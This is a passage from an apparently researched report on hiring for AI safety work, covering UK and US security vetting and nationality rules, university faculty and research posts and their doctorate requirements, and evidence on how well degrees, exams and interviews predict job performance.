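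Britain publishes little about waiting times for vetting, so applicants cannot tell how long theirs will take. The last detailed figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In November 2022, officials completed 54% of Developed Vetting cases within the 95-day target, up from 7% that April, and 36% of cases for the two lower clearances within the 25-day target. Jarvis, a minister, said in a written answer to Parliament (*Defence*, 2026) that the vetting service now meets its targets, but that the government will not release detailed figures for fear of harming national security.

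### The American levels

The two American clearances most relevant to AI testing are Secret and Top Secret. For a Secret clearance, investigators mainly check records, such as criminal and credit histories. For Top Secret, they normally also interview the applicant and people who know them. Neither has a fixed residence requirement like Britain's, but investigators must examine a "sufficient period" of the person's life, which is harder if the person has lived abroad.

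The government publishes times for both. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, covers the whole process from the first form to the decision in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported the times officials gave for employees of defence contractors.

| Clearance | Government-wide average, January–March 2026 | Target | Defence contractors, 2026 |
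|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 85 days | 40 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 148 days | 75 days | 243 days |

The government-wide averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which could easily include a researcher with addresses in three countries. The figures also need caution because *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found significant problems with the reliability of the government's data. For the investigation stage of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, the council's main report gives 67 days in April to June 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60.

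Vetting has become much faster since mid-2025, when Top Secret cases averaged 220 days, though the exact numbers are less clear than the trend. But the council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid vetting.

### What can count against an applicant

American officials judge applicants against 13 published guidelines, which the Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy, put into effect in June 2017. Each guideline lists conduct that may disqualify someone and circumstances that may excuse it. These are the ones most likely to affect AI safety researchers:

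| Concern | What can count against an applicant | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign contacts | Relatives, friends, colleagues or housemates who create a heightened risk of foreign pressure | Casual and infrequent contact; deep, long-standing ties to the United States |
| Foreign citizenship and loyalties | Acquiring another citizenship; hiding a foreign passport; working for a foreign government | Citizenship by birth or through parents; a country that poses little risk; official consent to the job |
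| Drugs | Any misuse; a stated intention to continue | Use that was rare or long ago; an established pattern of abstinence |
| Money | Unpaid debts; unfiled tax returns; unexplained wealth | Causes beyond the person's control, such as job loss; steady repayment; a legal source for the wealth |
| Omissions | Deliberately leaving out or falsifying facts | Correcting the record promptly, before anyone asks |

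All of these concerns can be mitigated in principle. A second citizenship does not disqualify an applicant by itself, and officials must weigh the whole of a person's life, including how old they were at the time of the conduct in question and whether they have changed since. But the Security Executive Agent requires officials to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security, and one serious concern can be enough for a refusal.

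The guideline on foreign loyalties lists working for a foreign government as a possible concern, which could affect Americans who gain AI safety experience abroad. The head of UK AISI's red team, for example, is an American. Britain presumably counts as a low-risk country, so this person could probably still get a US clearance. But none of CAISSI's teams was hiring in 2026, so an American who wanted experience of government AI testing that year might well have gone to London for it, and would have to account for that work when applying for a clearance later.

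British officials consider similar matters but publish less detail about how they weigh them. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a guide from UKSV, the service that carries out most of the checks, says the Developed Vetting interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, past drug use, finances, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views. The interviewer wants to know whether someone could bribe or blackmail the applicant. The guide says that what people find embarrassing usually has little security significance, but that applicants who lie about it can lose the clearance.

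Gaps in a record can cause problems even when there has been no misconduct. The Cabinet Office policy requires departments to verify three years of employment, and to check any time abroad that adds up to six months or more. Information that official records do not confirm may lead to further enquiries. Three years split between two fellowships, a personal grant and some unpaid research in Berkeley are harder to check than three years at one bank, even if the applicant's form is accurate. Applicants with this kind of history would benefit from keeping contracts, grant letters and the names of supervisors.

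Applicants from outside government also have weaker rights if officials refuse them clearance. British civil servants and contractors can appeal, first within the department and then to an independent panel, but applicants without a job offer cannot. The government also has no legal duty to tell new recruits why it refused them on security grounds.

### Who may apply

Nationality rules apply before vetting begins, and they also cover many posts that need no clearance. UK AISI has the most open rules. It can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but applicants for other jobs must meet the ordinary civil-service nationality rules.

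Those rules generally ban employing "aliens", whom the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* defines as people who are not British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens or British protected persons. Europeans with the right immigration status and some Turkish workers are exempt. Ministers can also reserve a post for UK nationals if it involves intelligence or other information that could damage national security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*, about a quarter of civil-service posts are reserved.

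A department can employ other foreigners under a renewable five-year certificate. To get one for a named person, it must show that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the person has exceptional qualifications or experience. This may be how UK AISI hires Americans, although neither the institute's careers page nor the rules confirm it.

Some technical campaigns have stricter eligibility rules than the careers page suggests, so applicants should also check each advert. The team leaders' advert describes a "technical leadership role" but applies the ordinary nationality rules and offers no visa sponsorship. The careers page also slightly overstates eligibility for non-technical jobs. It says indefinite leave to remain, Britain's permanent residence status, is sufficient, but under the Cabinet Office rules it counts only for people who qualified through the post-Brexit scheme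 for Europeans and their families.

CAISI employs only US citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. NIST allows other arrangements for some people who work with the centre but are not employees. The EU's AI Office normally requires citizenship of a member state. The staff rules let the Commission make exceptions for contract agents, but candidates can't count on getting one.

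The table applies these rules to five imaginary researchers, each with one citizenship. It ignores vetting.

| Researcher | UK AISI, technical | UK AISI, non-technical | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American in London on a work visa | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| Indian citizen working in California | Usually | Yes, with the right to work in Britain | No | No |
| German who has never lived in Britain | Usually | No | No | Yes |
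| Chinese citizen with an American doctorate | Usually | No | No | No |
| Briton who has spent five years in California | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Indian citizens have more options in Britain than Germans or Americans do because India is in the Commonwealth. This difference is unrelated to AI and mostly unrelated to security.

### A field whose members move

Vetting changes the results in that table. The Briton in California is eligible for every kind of job at UK AISI but may not have enough recent British residence for a Security Check. The German could get a visa, start a technical job that needs no clearance, and become eligible for one that does after two years. A newcomer to Britain on one of UK AISI's 24-month contracts would reach two years' residence only when the contract ended.

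New arrivals must wait much longer for Developed Vetting, which normally requires ten years' UK residence. Someone who moved to London in 2023, when the government set up its AI taskforce, would reach ten years in 2033.

It is hard to say how many researchers these rules affect, because good public data on citizenship in the field are lacking. But so much of the field is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area that people from elsewhere usually have to move for a job or fellowship, and people from either place have good reasons to spend time in the other. A career that includes a year in Berkeley, a year in London and co-authors in Beijing and Toronto looks ideal to an AI safety employer, but it gives a vetting officer a lot to check.

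### Is the vetting worth it?

Government testers handle models with their safeguards removed, know which attacks work against them and may learn what the intelligence services know about other countries' weapons. The argument for vetting is that one dishonest tester could pass all this to a foreign state. A single leak might also persuade developers to stop sharing their models, which they do voluntarily.

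Vetting reduces this risk by an unknown amount. The Cabinet Office policy states that the checks cannot provide guarantees and that they offer only a "snapshot" of a person. The United States has tried to address this by largely replacing periodic reinvestigations of clearance holders with continuous automated checks.

The main objection is that vetting favours people with conventional lives: one country, steady jobs, few foreign friends and complete records. Both governments deny that this is the aim. The British policy does not require anyone "to conform to a given template", and the American guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin. But officials can only approve what they can verify, and when any doubt counts against the applicant, an honest person with an unusual history will sometimes be refused. Neither government's guidance includes refusal rates by career or background,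 so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

The objection is stronger against blanket citizenship rules than against vetting, which at least examines the individual. A citizenship rule excludes a Canadian with twenty years in Boston and admits an American who has lived abroad since childhood. UK AISI's experience also suggests that developers can trust a testing team that includes non-citizens. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos while an American led the institute's red team. But the US is a close ally of the UK and the country where Mythos was made, so this is only weak evidence of how a developer would react to a tester from China.

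### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep jobs unclassified where possible. A programmer can build testing software or test public models without seeing state secrets, and cleared colleagues can run the software on sensitive material. UK AISI's unvetted posts allow this division of work, but people in them may have limited promotion prospects because its team leaders need a Security Check.

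Governments can also let people start before vetting is complete. British departments may make conditional appointments after assessing the risk. In the United States, about 80% of people undergoing vetting can begin work after a preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data. That check usually takes less than a month. It does not by itself give access to classified files, and a recruit who later fails the full process may lose the job. UKSV advises applicants not to leave their current employer until their clearance is granted. This is sensible for applicants, but those who follow the advice cannot start early.

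Employers can avoid making matters worse by not requiring candidates to already hold a clearance. British policy forbids this requirement except for urgent, short-term posts. CAISSI's cyber job required an existing clearance, which in practice limited it to people who had already worked for the government, the armed forces or their contractors.

Researchers who cannot join a government body can sometimes work for it from outside, for example on a UK AISI grant. Grants suit research on published models or general alignment methods. However, the American vetting guidelines apply to contractors, consultants and grantees who need classified information, as they do to employees.

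## Universities: the doctorate for professors and the posts that do without it

Universities can hire many researchers whom governments cannot. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of a yearly survey, gives demographic data on 246 of the assistant professors hired by computing departments in the United States and Canada in 2025. At least 64 were nonresidents, which broadly means foreigners without permanent residence. CAISSI's citizenship rule would have excluded most of them. But universities are stricter about degrees than the government testing bodies. Nearly all universities require a doctorate for a professorship, and the research jobs open to people without one are mostly temporary.

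### Seven adverts for professors

A faculty line is a continuing professorial post in a university's budget, usually tenured or leading to tenure. Someone on the "tenure track" works for several years before the university evaluates them and either makes the job permanent or ends it.

In November 2026, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised for a *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI*. The advertisement lists AI safety first among suitable research areas, which also include fairness, auditing and model evaluation. Candidates must have a PhD in a related field by August 2027, when the job starts. The salary is $120,000 to $140,000.

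"Trustworthy AI" is a common label for such posts, and it covers much more than AI safety. *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027*, from CISPA, a German research centre for cybersecurity, includes privacy and computer vision. The University of Luxembourg's *Full Professor Or Associate Professor (Promotion Track) in Trustworthy and Sovereign AI*, a chair supported by Google, lists expertise in AI safety as an asset but not a requirement. Other universities recruit even more broadly. Stanford University's *Computer Science Assistant or untenured Associate Professor* is open to every area of computer science, Harvey Mudd College's *Jenna and Paul Segal Endowed Professorship of Artificial Intelligence* is for AI in general, and UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* combines AI with policy. Only the University of York's *Lecturer in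 AI Safety*, from 2025, has AI safety in its title.

| Employer | Post | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| UMBC | Assistant professor, trustworthy AI | Finished by August 2027 |
| Stanford University | Assistant or untenured associate professor, computer science | Finished or nearly finished |
| Harvey Mudd College | Endowed professorship, AI | Finished by the time of appointment |
| UC San Diego | Assistant professor, AI and public policy | Finished, or an equivalent degree, or the thesis stage reached |
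| CISPA | Tenure-track faculty, trustworthy AI | Finished or nearly finished |
| University of Luxembourg | Full or associate professor, trustworthy AI | Finished, in computer science, mathematics or engineering |
| University of York | Lecturer, AI safety | Doctorate "or equivalent experience" |

York's wording is close to what UK AISI used for research scientists in 2024, but most community-trained researchers would still struggle to get the job. York wanted publications that spanned AI and safety analysis, the branch of engineering that studies how systems such as cars or aircraft might fail. MATS and ARENA concentrate on other subjects. The post is also unusual because the recruit spends three years as a research fellow, funded by a gift from the Joan & Irwin Jacobs Foundation, before becoming a lecturer in 2028.

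### Why professors need the degree

Supervising doctoral students is a large part of a professor's job. Stanford expects its recruit to "build and lead a team of graduate students" doing PhD research, and a university has some reason to hesitate before having someone who has never written a thesis supervise other people's. At senior level, the University of Luxembourg also asks applicants to list the doctoral theses they have supervised. Someone who had mentored a dozen MATS fellows but supervised no doctoral theses would have nothing to list.

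Professors also have to raise money. Luxembourg asks applicants for details of the main research projects they have won in the past five years. Community-trained researchers may also have won grants, but often small ones that paid for a few months of their own time. Whether someone without a doctorate may lead a larger grant depends on the funder and the university, but some places clearly allow it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a permanent post advertised in October 2026, requires a strong record of winning outside funding but accepts equivalent experience in place of a PhD.

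CISPA evaluates recruits for tenure in the fifth year, considering their research, ability to lead a group, outside funding and contribution to the scientific community. Someone without a doctorate could in principle do well on all four, but universities usually consult professors elsewhere, who compare the candidate with others at the same stage, almost all of whom have doctorates. A failed appointment is also expensive, because CISPA gives each recruit the money for three full-time researchers throughout the tenure track, so a hiring committee will probably feel safer with a conventional record.

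People sometimes cite accreditation, in which outside bodies approve universities and their courses, as another reason to require a doctorate. American accreditors generally expect those who teach graduate students to hold the highest degree in their subject, but they let universities make a case for people with other qualifications. Neither UMBC nor Stanford mentions accreditation in its advert.

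None of these reasons makes the rule unavoidable, since York did without it for a lectureship. Supervision is the strongest reason. The rest is largely custom and caution, and perhaps convenience, because a degree requirement is an easy way to shorten a long list of applicants even if, as in Spence's model, the degree taught them nothing.

### Fewer jobs, a larger share of them in AI

Each year Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute analyses the tenure-track jobs that American computer science departments advertise. Wills (2024), in *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, found 865 positions at 423 institutions, 21% of them in the group of subjects that includes AI. The share was 18% the year before, according to the Computing Research Association's bulletin.

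By 2026 the share had reached 29%, the highest on record, but there were only 588 positions, at 311 institutions. These figures come from Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, which does not name the analysis behind them, though they appear to continue Wills's series. Its claim that nearly half the positions are "AI-related" is misleading because that figure includes cybersecurity.

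If the two sets of figures are comparable, the number of AI positions has not grown, since 21% of 865 is about 180 and 29% of 588 is about 170. AI's share rose mainly because departments are advertising far fewer jobs in other fields. The figures also combine AI, machine learning and data mining, and AI safety is a small part of that group.

This is a different market from the one CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described in 2022. The number of computer science students had risen much faster than the number of professors, and universities had begun to restrict access to courses. The likelier cause was that universities had not created enough posts. CSET found little evidence for the common explanation that technology companies were luring professors away. Many new doctorate holders still wanted academic careers, and the number entering academia each year had stayed fairly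 constant.

Student demand has since fallen. The number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, dropped by 17% in 2025, to 555, and Stanford's fell by about 10% (MarketWatch, 2026). Staff at several institutions said their departments had rushed to hire when interest peaked around 2023 and now had too many instructors. A university cannot easily retrain a tenured database expert in AI safety, so a surplus can leave little money for new subjects.

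CSET's doubts about poaching still look sound. According to CRA, only 7.5% of the departures that computing departments reported in 2025 were to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other academic jobs. That count leaves out people who went straight from their doctorate to a company and never became professors. Departments filled 303 of 388 open assistant professorships. When jobs of any rank stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down an offer (46% of responses), followed by failure to find a suitable person (21%). A shortage of people with doctorates is therefore not the main obstacle, and a department with enough qualified applicants has little reason to relax its degree rule.

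Outside computer science, describing a post as AI-related has become a way to get it approved. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen philosophy departments were looking for tenure-track specialists in AI in autumn 2026. Joshua Thurow, who chairs a department in San Antonio, said that departments want something their administrators will be excited about. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Harvard's dean of science used AI-themed searches to win at least five posts during a hiring freeze. Those posts are for scientists who will apply AI to their own subjects, such as landscape ecology. Some of the new philosophers may well work on questions close to alignment, but most of this hiring will add little to AI safety research.

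### From doctorate to professorship

Departments reported to CRA the previous positions of 218 new assistant professors. Only 17% came directly from a PhD, while 38% came from a postdoc, a temporary research job for people who have recently finished a doctorate, and 34% moved from other universities.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 American universities and found that the time between doctorate and first faculty post had lengthened over two decades in every branch of the subject. It attributed this partly to a shortage of faculty posts and a rapid increase in postdocs. Nearly half of the group's professors appointed in 2024 worked on AI.

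Only 10% to 20% of PhDs get permanent academic posts, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. That estimate seems to cover all subjects, and the odds in AI may be better.

### Research jobs outside the faculty

Universities employ many researchers who are not on a faculty line. Practice varies, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

| Post | Who pays | Length | Supervision and grants | Doctorate |
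|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | Grants or gifts | One to three years, often renewable | May lead research and sometimes grants; doctoral students usually need a professor as well | Usually required, sometimes with experience as an alternative |
| Postdoc | A professor's grant | One to three years | Helps with students; seldom leads large grants | Required or nearly finished |
| Research assistant or engineer | A professor's grant | As long as the project | Neither | Often not required |
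| Professor of the practice | The university, mainly for teaching | Renewable terms of a few years | Varies | Sometimes waived for people with strong careers elsewhere |
| Visiting fellow | The visitor's own employer or an outside funder | Months to a year or two | Rarely either | Often waived |

Research scientists can be well paid. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertised a post at the Center for Human-Compatible AI for $124,200 to $156,000, which compares well with UMBC's salary for a professor. But the contract was for one year, and any extension depended on performance and continued funding.

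Postdocs often depend on one grant. King's College London (2026) advertised a job in technical AI safety at £45,031 to £63,350, paid from a grant by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The project concerns probes, which monitor a language model's internal activity as it runs. Wharton's *Postdoctoral Researcher in the Mathematical Foundations of AI*, a job focused on alignment, lasts one year, and renewal depends on available funds. The philanthropic money that supports much of the informal AI safety community also pays for some of its university jobs, but those jobs normally require a doctorate.

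Research assistant posts are the most realistic option for someone without a doctorate, because British universities generally use the title for people who have not finished one. The University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) describes a job in the group of Yarin Gal, UK AISI's former research director, at £35,681 to £39,424. The lowest-paid technical staff at UK AISI earn £65,000. The Oxford job ends in October 2027 unless the project gets more money, so it could make sense as a year of training under a leading researcher but hardly as a career.

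Some adverts cover more than one grade. The University of York's *Safe AI Foundation Models* (2026) is for a research associate or a fellow, with a salary of £37,694 to £56,535, so York can set the grade after seeing who applies.

The professor of the practice is closer to a conventional academic career. Brown University's *Professor of the Practice in Computer Science* (2026) offers a renewable three-year term, with the chance of promotion and longer contracts later. The professor teaches basic and advanced AI courses. The post could suit an experienced engineer from an AI company who wants to influence students, but it would be much less suitable for a researcher who wants to spend most of the week on experiments.

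University centres often have gifts and grants of their own, so they can create posts that ordinary departments would not. In autumn 2026 the Oxford Martin School was recruiting for a two-year post on AI verification and governance, which paid £50,067 to £59,396 and called for advanced technical expertise and the ability to do independent research. Job titles at these centres can be misleading. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised for an *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* with the duties of a regular academic, including teaching, examining and admissions, but the job is fixed-term and does not lead to tenure.

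Research bodies that do not award degrees have more freedom to hire people without doctorates. The Alan Turing Institute's distinguished scientist will earn £96,000 to £115,000 and lead a team that trains language models and studies how to evaluate them and interpret their inner workings. The institute accepts publications, widely used software or models as evidence of an outstanding record. The post carries most of a professor's powers but does not require a doctorate, though few people without one will also have led large grants and won international recognition. South Korea placed its national AI safety institute inside a state electronics institute, and Singapore placed its own inside a university. Staff there presumably come under the host's rules for researchers rather than a ministry's.

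In nearly all these jobs, the researcher depends on someone else's grant or a centre's next donation, and may have to spend part of a one-year contract looking for another. People without doctorates can do a great deal of university research in AI safety, but they will seldom choose the topic, because the professor who holds the grant does that.

### Is a doctorate worth the time?

In the best-known argument for a doctorate in AI safety, Gleave says that about five years of close supervision teach a person to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. One objection is that people can learn this on the job, and companies do hire on that basis. OpenAI asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience for one alignment post. For another post, on misalignment, it describes degrees as "nice to have but not required" but asks for at least four years' experience in red-teaming, security research or a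 related field. Beginners need a way to get that experience, and a doctorate is one of the few in which an institution pays them to spend years learning research. MATS offers similar mentoring, but it lasts only months.

A second argument is that professors can influence others by teaching hundreds of students, supervising some of them closely, hiring researchers and persuading colleagues that a subject is respectable. Few professors concentrate on catastrophic risks from AI, so one more might make a noticeable difference, especially at a university that has none. Doubters answer that the strongest doctoral students tend to choose the most famous departments, where jobs are hardest to get, and that much of a safety professor's value lies in training students who were already interested. The second objection seems weaker, because the field is short of people to supervise newcomers.

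The influence also comes late. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032, leave a two-year postdoc in 2034 and, on CISPA's timetable, face a tenure evaluation around 2039. For anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years, this delay is close to a decisive objection. But the work starts before tenure. Doctoral students publish and mentor undergraduates, and a new assistant professor can supervise from the first year. Students can also leave, as Rajkumar did to join the British government. The delay therefore counts heavily against taking a doctorate only to become a professor, but less against taking one for the research done during it.

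*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post written around 2023 by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, predicted that public interest would bring in academics faster than independent researchers. The post argued that this would make a PhD more useful in one way, because a career in alignment would be easier to pursue at a university, but less useful in another, because so many others would already be doing academic-style research.

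In the comments, one reader argued that serious AI conferences mostly accept papers that show a method working or use theory to explain something already observed, so a student worried about systems that do not exist yet would struggle to publish enough for a thesis. The reader expected new money to go to making current models obey their developers, to "responsible use" and to old-fashioned hazard analysis, and gave York's safety laboratory as an example of established work. The adverts of 2025 and 2026 fit that forecast well. York's lectureship combines AI with safety analysis, and UMBC groups AI safety with fairness and auditing.

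Other readers were more hopeful. One expected universities to take up interpretability and work on making models robust against attack, which many safety researchers value. Another thought most academic output would be irrelevant to the largest risks, but that universities are so big that a tiny fraction of their work could still prove critical. A further argument was that academics can apply to ordinary research funders, which leaves more of the field's philanthropic money for independent researchers, who have fewer sources of funding. However, ordinary funders may steer the work towards topics they already like.

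One comment went further and suggested that computer scientists will accept someone without a degree as a legitimate researcher if they follow academic social norms. This is plausible for co-writing papers, since conferences don't review authors' degrees. The job adverts show that it does not extend to professorships.

Doctoral fellowships in AI safety make it easier for students to choose subjects that ordinary funders would not support, because the students depend less on a supervisor's grants. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has offered a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin that pays tuition and a living allowance to students working on existential risks from AI. But students must still win a place on a doctoral programme and write a thesis that satisfies academic examiners, and the degree takes as long as any other.

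## Do degrees, exams and skills tests pick better people?

Psychologists have compared applicants' scores with their later job performance in many occupations, and economists have studied what happened when governments introduced exams or dropped degree requirements. The results mostly favour tests that resemble the job. Almost none of this work concerns researchers, so it offers only indirect guidance for AI safety hiring.

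### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

The usual measure of a selection method is its validity coefficient, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, often as rated by a supervisor. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Even good methods rarely average more than about 0.4.

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores on a test with a validity of 0.3. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 of the recruits will be better at the job than the typical applicant. Choosing at random would give about 50. The employer will also reject about 40 people who would have been better than the typical applicant.

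The same test helps an employer more when more people apply. If 1,000 people apply for the 100 jobs, the average recruit will perform better than about 70% of applicants. That figure would be about 77% if the test's validity were 0.42, and 55% if it were 0.07.

Validity is hard to measure because employers see only how the people they hire perform. In the first example, everyone hired scored in the top half, so their scores vary much less than those of all applicants. The correlation is 0.3 among all applicants but would be about 0.19 among the recruits. Statisticians call this range restriction, and they can correct for it if they know how much the range has narrowed.

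### How the estimates fell

For more than twenty years, the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who ranked work samples, structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability highest as predictors of job performance. In 2022, a team led by the psychologist Paul Sackett re-analysed the evidence and concluded that earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the error and its consequences.

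About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Most had been hired on some basis other than the test, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have. Researchers still applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants. In the example above, the correction that properly turns 0.19 back into 0.3 would turn a figure that was already 0.3 into 0.46.

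The table compares the old and new estimates. A method's validity falls below the "weak case" in about one setting in ten. The last column applies the new estimate to the example of 200 applicants for 100 jobs.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Weak case | Recruits better than the typical applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63 |
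| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52 |

In a structured interview, the panel asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers the same way, which works about twice as well as an ordinary conversation. A work sample is an exercise taken from the job, such as UK AISI's coding tests. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods designed for a particular job tend to beat general measures of ability or personality. They also stress how much the results vary. The validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across most settings, so a badly designed one can easily do worse than a good reasoning test.

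The case for cognitive tests has weakened further. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century found a validity of 0.23, perhaps because more jobs now depend on teamwork. Cognitive tests also add less to other methods than psychologists used to think. Sackett and colleagues calculate that dropping the cognitive test from a set of six methods lowers the set's overall validity from 0.61 to 0.56, whereas the old figures showed a drop from 0.66 to 0.46. Cognitive tests also produce the largest gap between Black and white Americans' average scores, so an employer that leaves them out may recruit a more diverse group with little loss of validity. Work samples also produce a large gap, but structured interviews produce a much smaller one.

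Reasoning tests can still make sense for EPSO. Work samples and job-knowledge tests suit people who already know the job, and many of EPSO's applicants are new graduates. EPSO also could not give 174,727 people a structured interview. Cognitive tests are cheap to run on that scale, and they have long been strong predictors of how well people learn in training, though Sackett's team has not yet rechecked that finding. The argument for using them to eliminate AI safety specialists is much weaker, because these specialists are few and already trained.

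### Replies to the re-analysis

Critics accept that some old corrections were too large but object to making no correction at all. If a company hired its staff using a reasoning test, their scores on any similar test will fall in a narrow range, even years later. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only when the two tests are very closely related and the company hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They think few of the studies meet both conditions.

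The critics also point to evidence that employees' scores on cognitive tests are typically spread only about 70% as widely as applicants' scores. Correcting for this with the simplest formula would raise the validity of cognitive tests from 0.31 to about 0.42, which would match structured interviews if the interview figure did not change. Another objection is that the re-analysis does not separate complex jobs from simple ones. AI safety research is complex, so cognitive tests might predict performance better there than they do on average.

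The exact ranking is therefore uncertain. But the critics mainly argue that the new figure for cognitive tests is too low, which is no reason for an employer to abandon structured interviews or work samples. Both did well in the 1998 and 2022 analyses.

### Years of education and experience

Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of years of education at only about 0.10, and the comparison by Sackett's team has no updated figure. The 0.10 figure is a poor guide to the value of a doctorate because it counts years of study in any subject, so a doctorate in medieval history would count the same as one in machine learning.

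The figure for experience, 0.07, weakens the case for counting years. UK AISI once gave its team's total years of frontier AI experience as its main performance measure, and NIST requires a year of specialised experience for its testing jobs. NIST's rule is easier to defend, because people may learn much more in their first year than in their tenth. A one-year minimum could then be useful even though additional years predict almost nothing.

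### What exams did for American government

A test can predict individual performance without improving the organisation that adopts it, because managers may respond by changing something else. The Pendleton Act of 1883 created a natural experiment in the United States by requiring competitive exams for some federal jobs. Politicians had previously given these jobs largely to supporters and acquaintances.

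Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the customs service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue. The exams tested practical skills, such as bookkeeping for clerks. They initially applied only in the 11 districts with at least 50 employees, and only to jobs that paid $900 a year or more. Moreira and Pérez compared these districts with smaller ones before and after the reform, using staff and financial records from 1871 to 1893.

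The reform made new recruits to the exam posts 9 percentage points more likely to have worked in a profession and 11 points less likely to have had an unskilled job. Staff turnover over two years fell by 27%. But the economists found no clear improvement in the revenue that districts collected per dollar spent.

The reform may have had limited success partly because managers could still hire freely for jobs paying less than $900, and the share of staff in those jobs nearly doubled. Politicians also still chose the head of each district. In the published 2024 version of their study, Moreira and Pérez describe this incomplete coverage as key to the reform's limited success. A modern department could weaken its rules in the same way by holding strict competitions for permanent posts while filling more and more jobs by exception.

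The Post Office did better. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) followed 2,319 cities from 1875 to 1905, as the reform spread from 23 of them to nearly 600. Delivery errors fell by 15–20% in cities that came under the new rules. Staff backgrounds hardly changed, so better selection does not seem to explain this. Before the reform, many postal workers lost their jobs around presidential elections. Fewer did afterwards, and service improved most in election years.

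The two results are compatible, since the customs study covered few districts and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the Post Office. Revenue per dollar also would not reflect all faster or more accurate work. Turnover fell in both services, which suggests that an AI testing centre could gain as much from keeping its staff as from choosing them better. The dismissals at NIST in 2025 and UK AISI's 24-month contracts may therefore matter as much as either employer's tests.

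Other studies give more direct support to exams. Moreira and Pérez cite two in which civil servants with higher exam scores later performed better. They also cite one from Mexico, where pupils did better with teachers hired through an exam than with those chosen by the teachers' union.

### Who gained from the exams

*Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022) examines the social background of federal employees in Washington, where the 1883 act covered mid-level clerical and technical jobs but exempted labourers and bureau chiefs. The economists compared recruits to covered and exempt jobs before and after the reform, using records of about 25,000 newly hired men. They searched earlier censuses for the recruits' families and found full information on the parents of about 12%.

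Recruits hired through the exams had wealthier parents, by an average of six places on a scale of 100. The share whose fathers were professionals rose by five percentage points, an increase of nearly half, while the shares of immigrants and immigrants' children fell. The share of Black employees was already low and did not change.

The exams covered little more than spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic, and over half of the applicants with only basic schooling passed. But passing was not enough to be hired, because officials had to choose from the four highest scorers. Within a year tutors were advertising, and preparation books followed.

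Moreira and Pérez explain the result as a shift from hiring for connections to hiring for education. The exams helped "educated outsiders", people with good schooling but no friends in government. Poorer applicants lost ground because it had been easier for them to get connections through political parties than to get an education. The effect was strongest among people from states where schooling was most unequal. Moreira and Pérez do not recommend a return to patronage.

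By the same reasoning, the effect of an exam in AI safety would depend on what it replaced. If it replaces hiring through friends in London and San Francisco, a well-advertised exam should help experienced professionals who know nobody in the field. It could still harm self-taught applicants if it tests material that universities teach but the job does not require.

### Discretion and patronage in Brazil

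Defenders of informal hiring argue that managers know things about their acquaintances that no exam can measure. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) tested a version of this claim in Brazilian local government. It combined job records for 1997 to 2014 with data on about two million political supporters (local council candidates and campaign donors).

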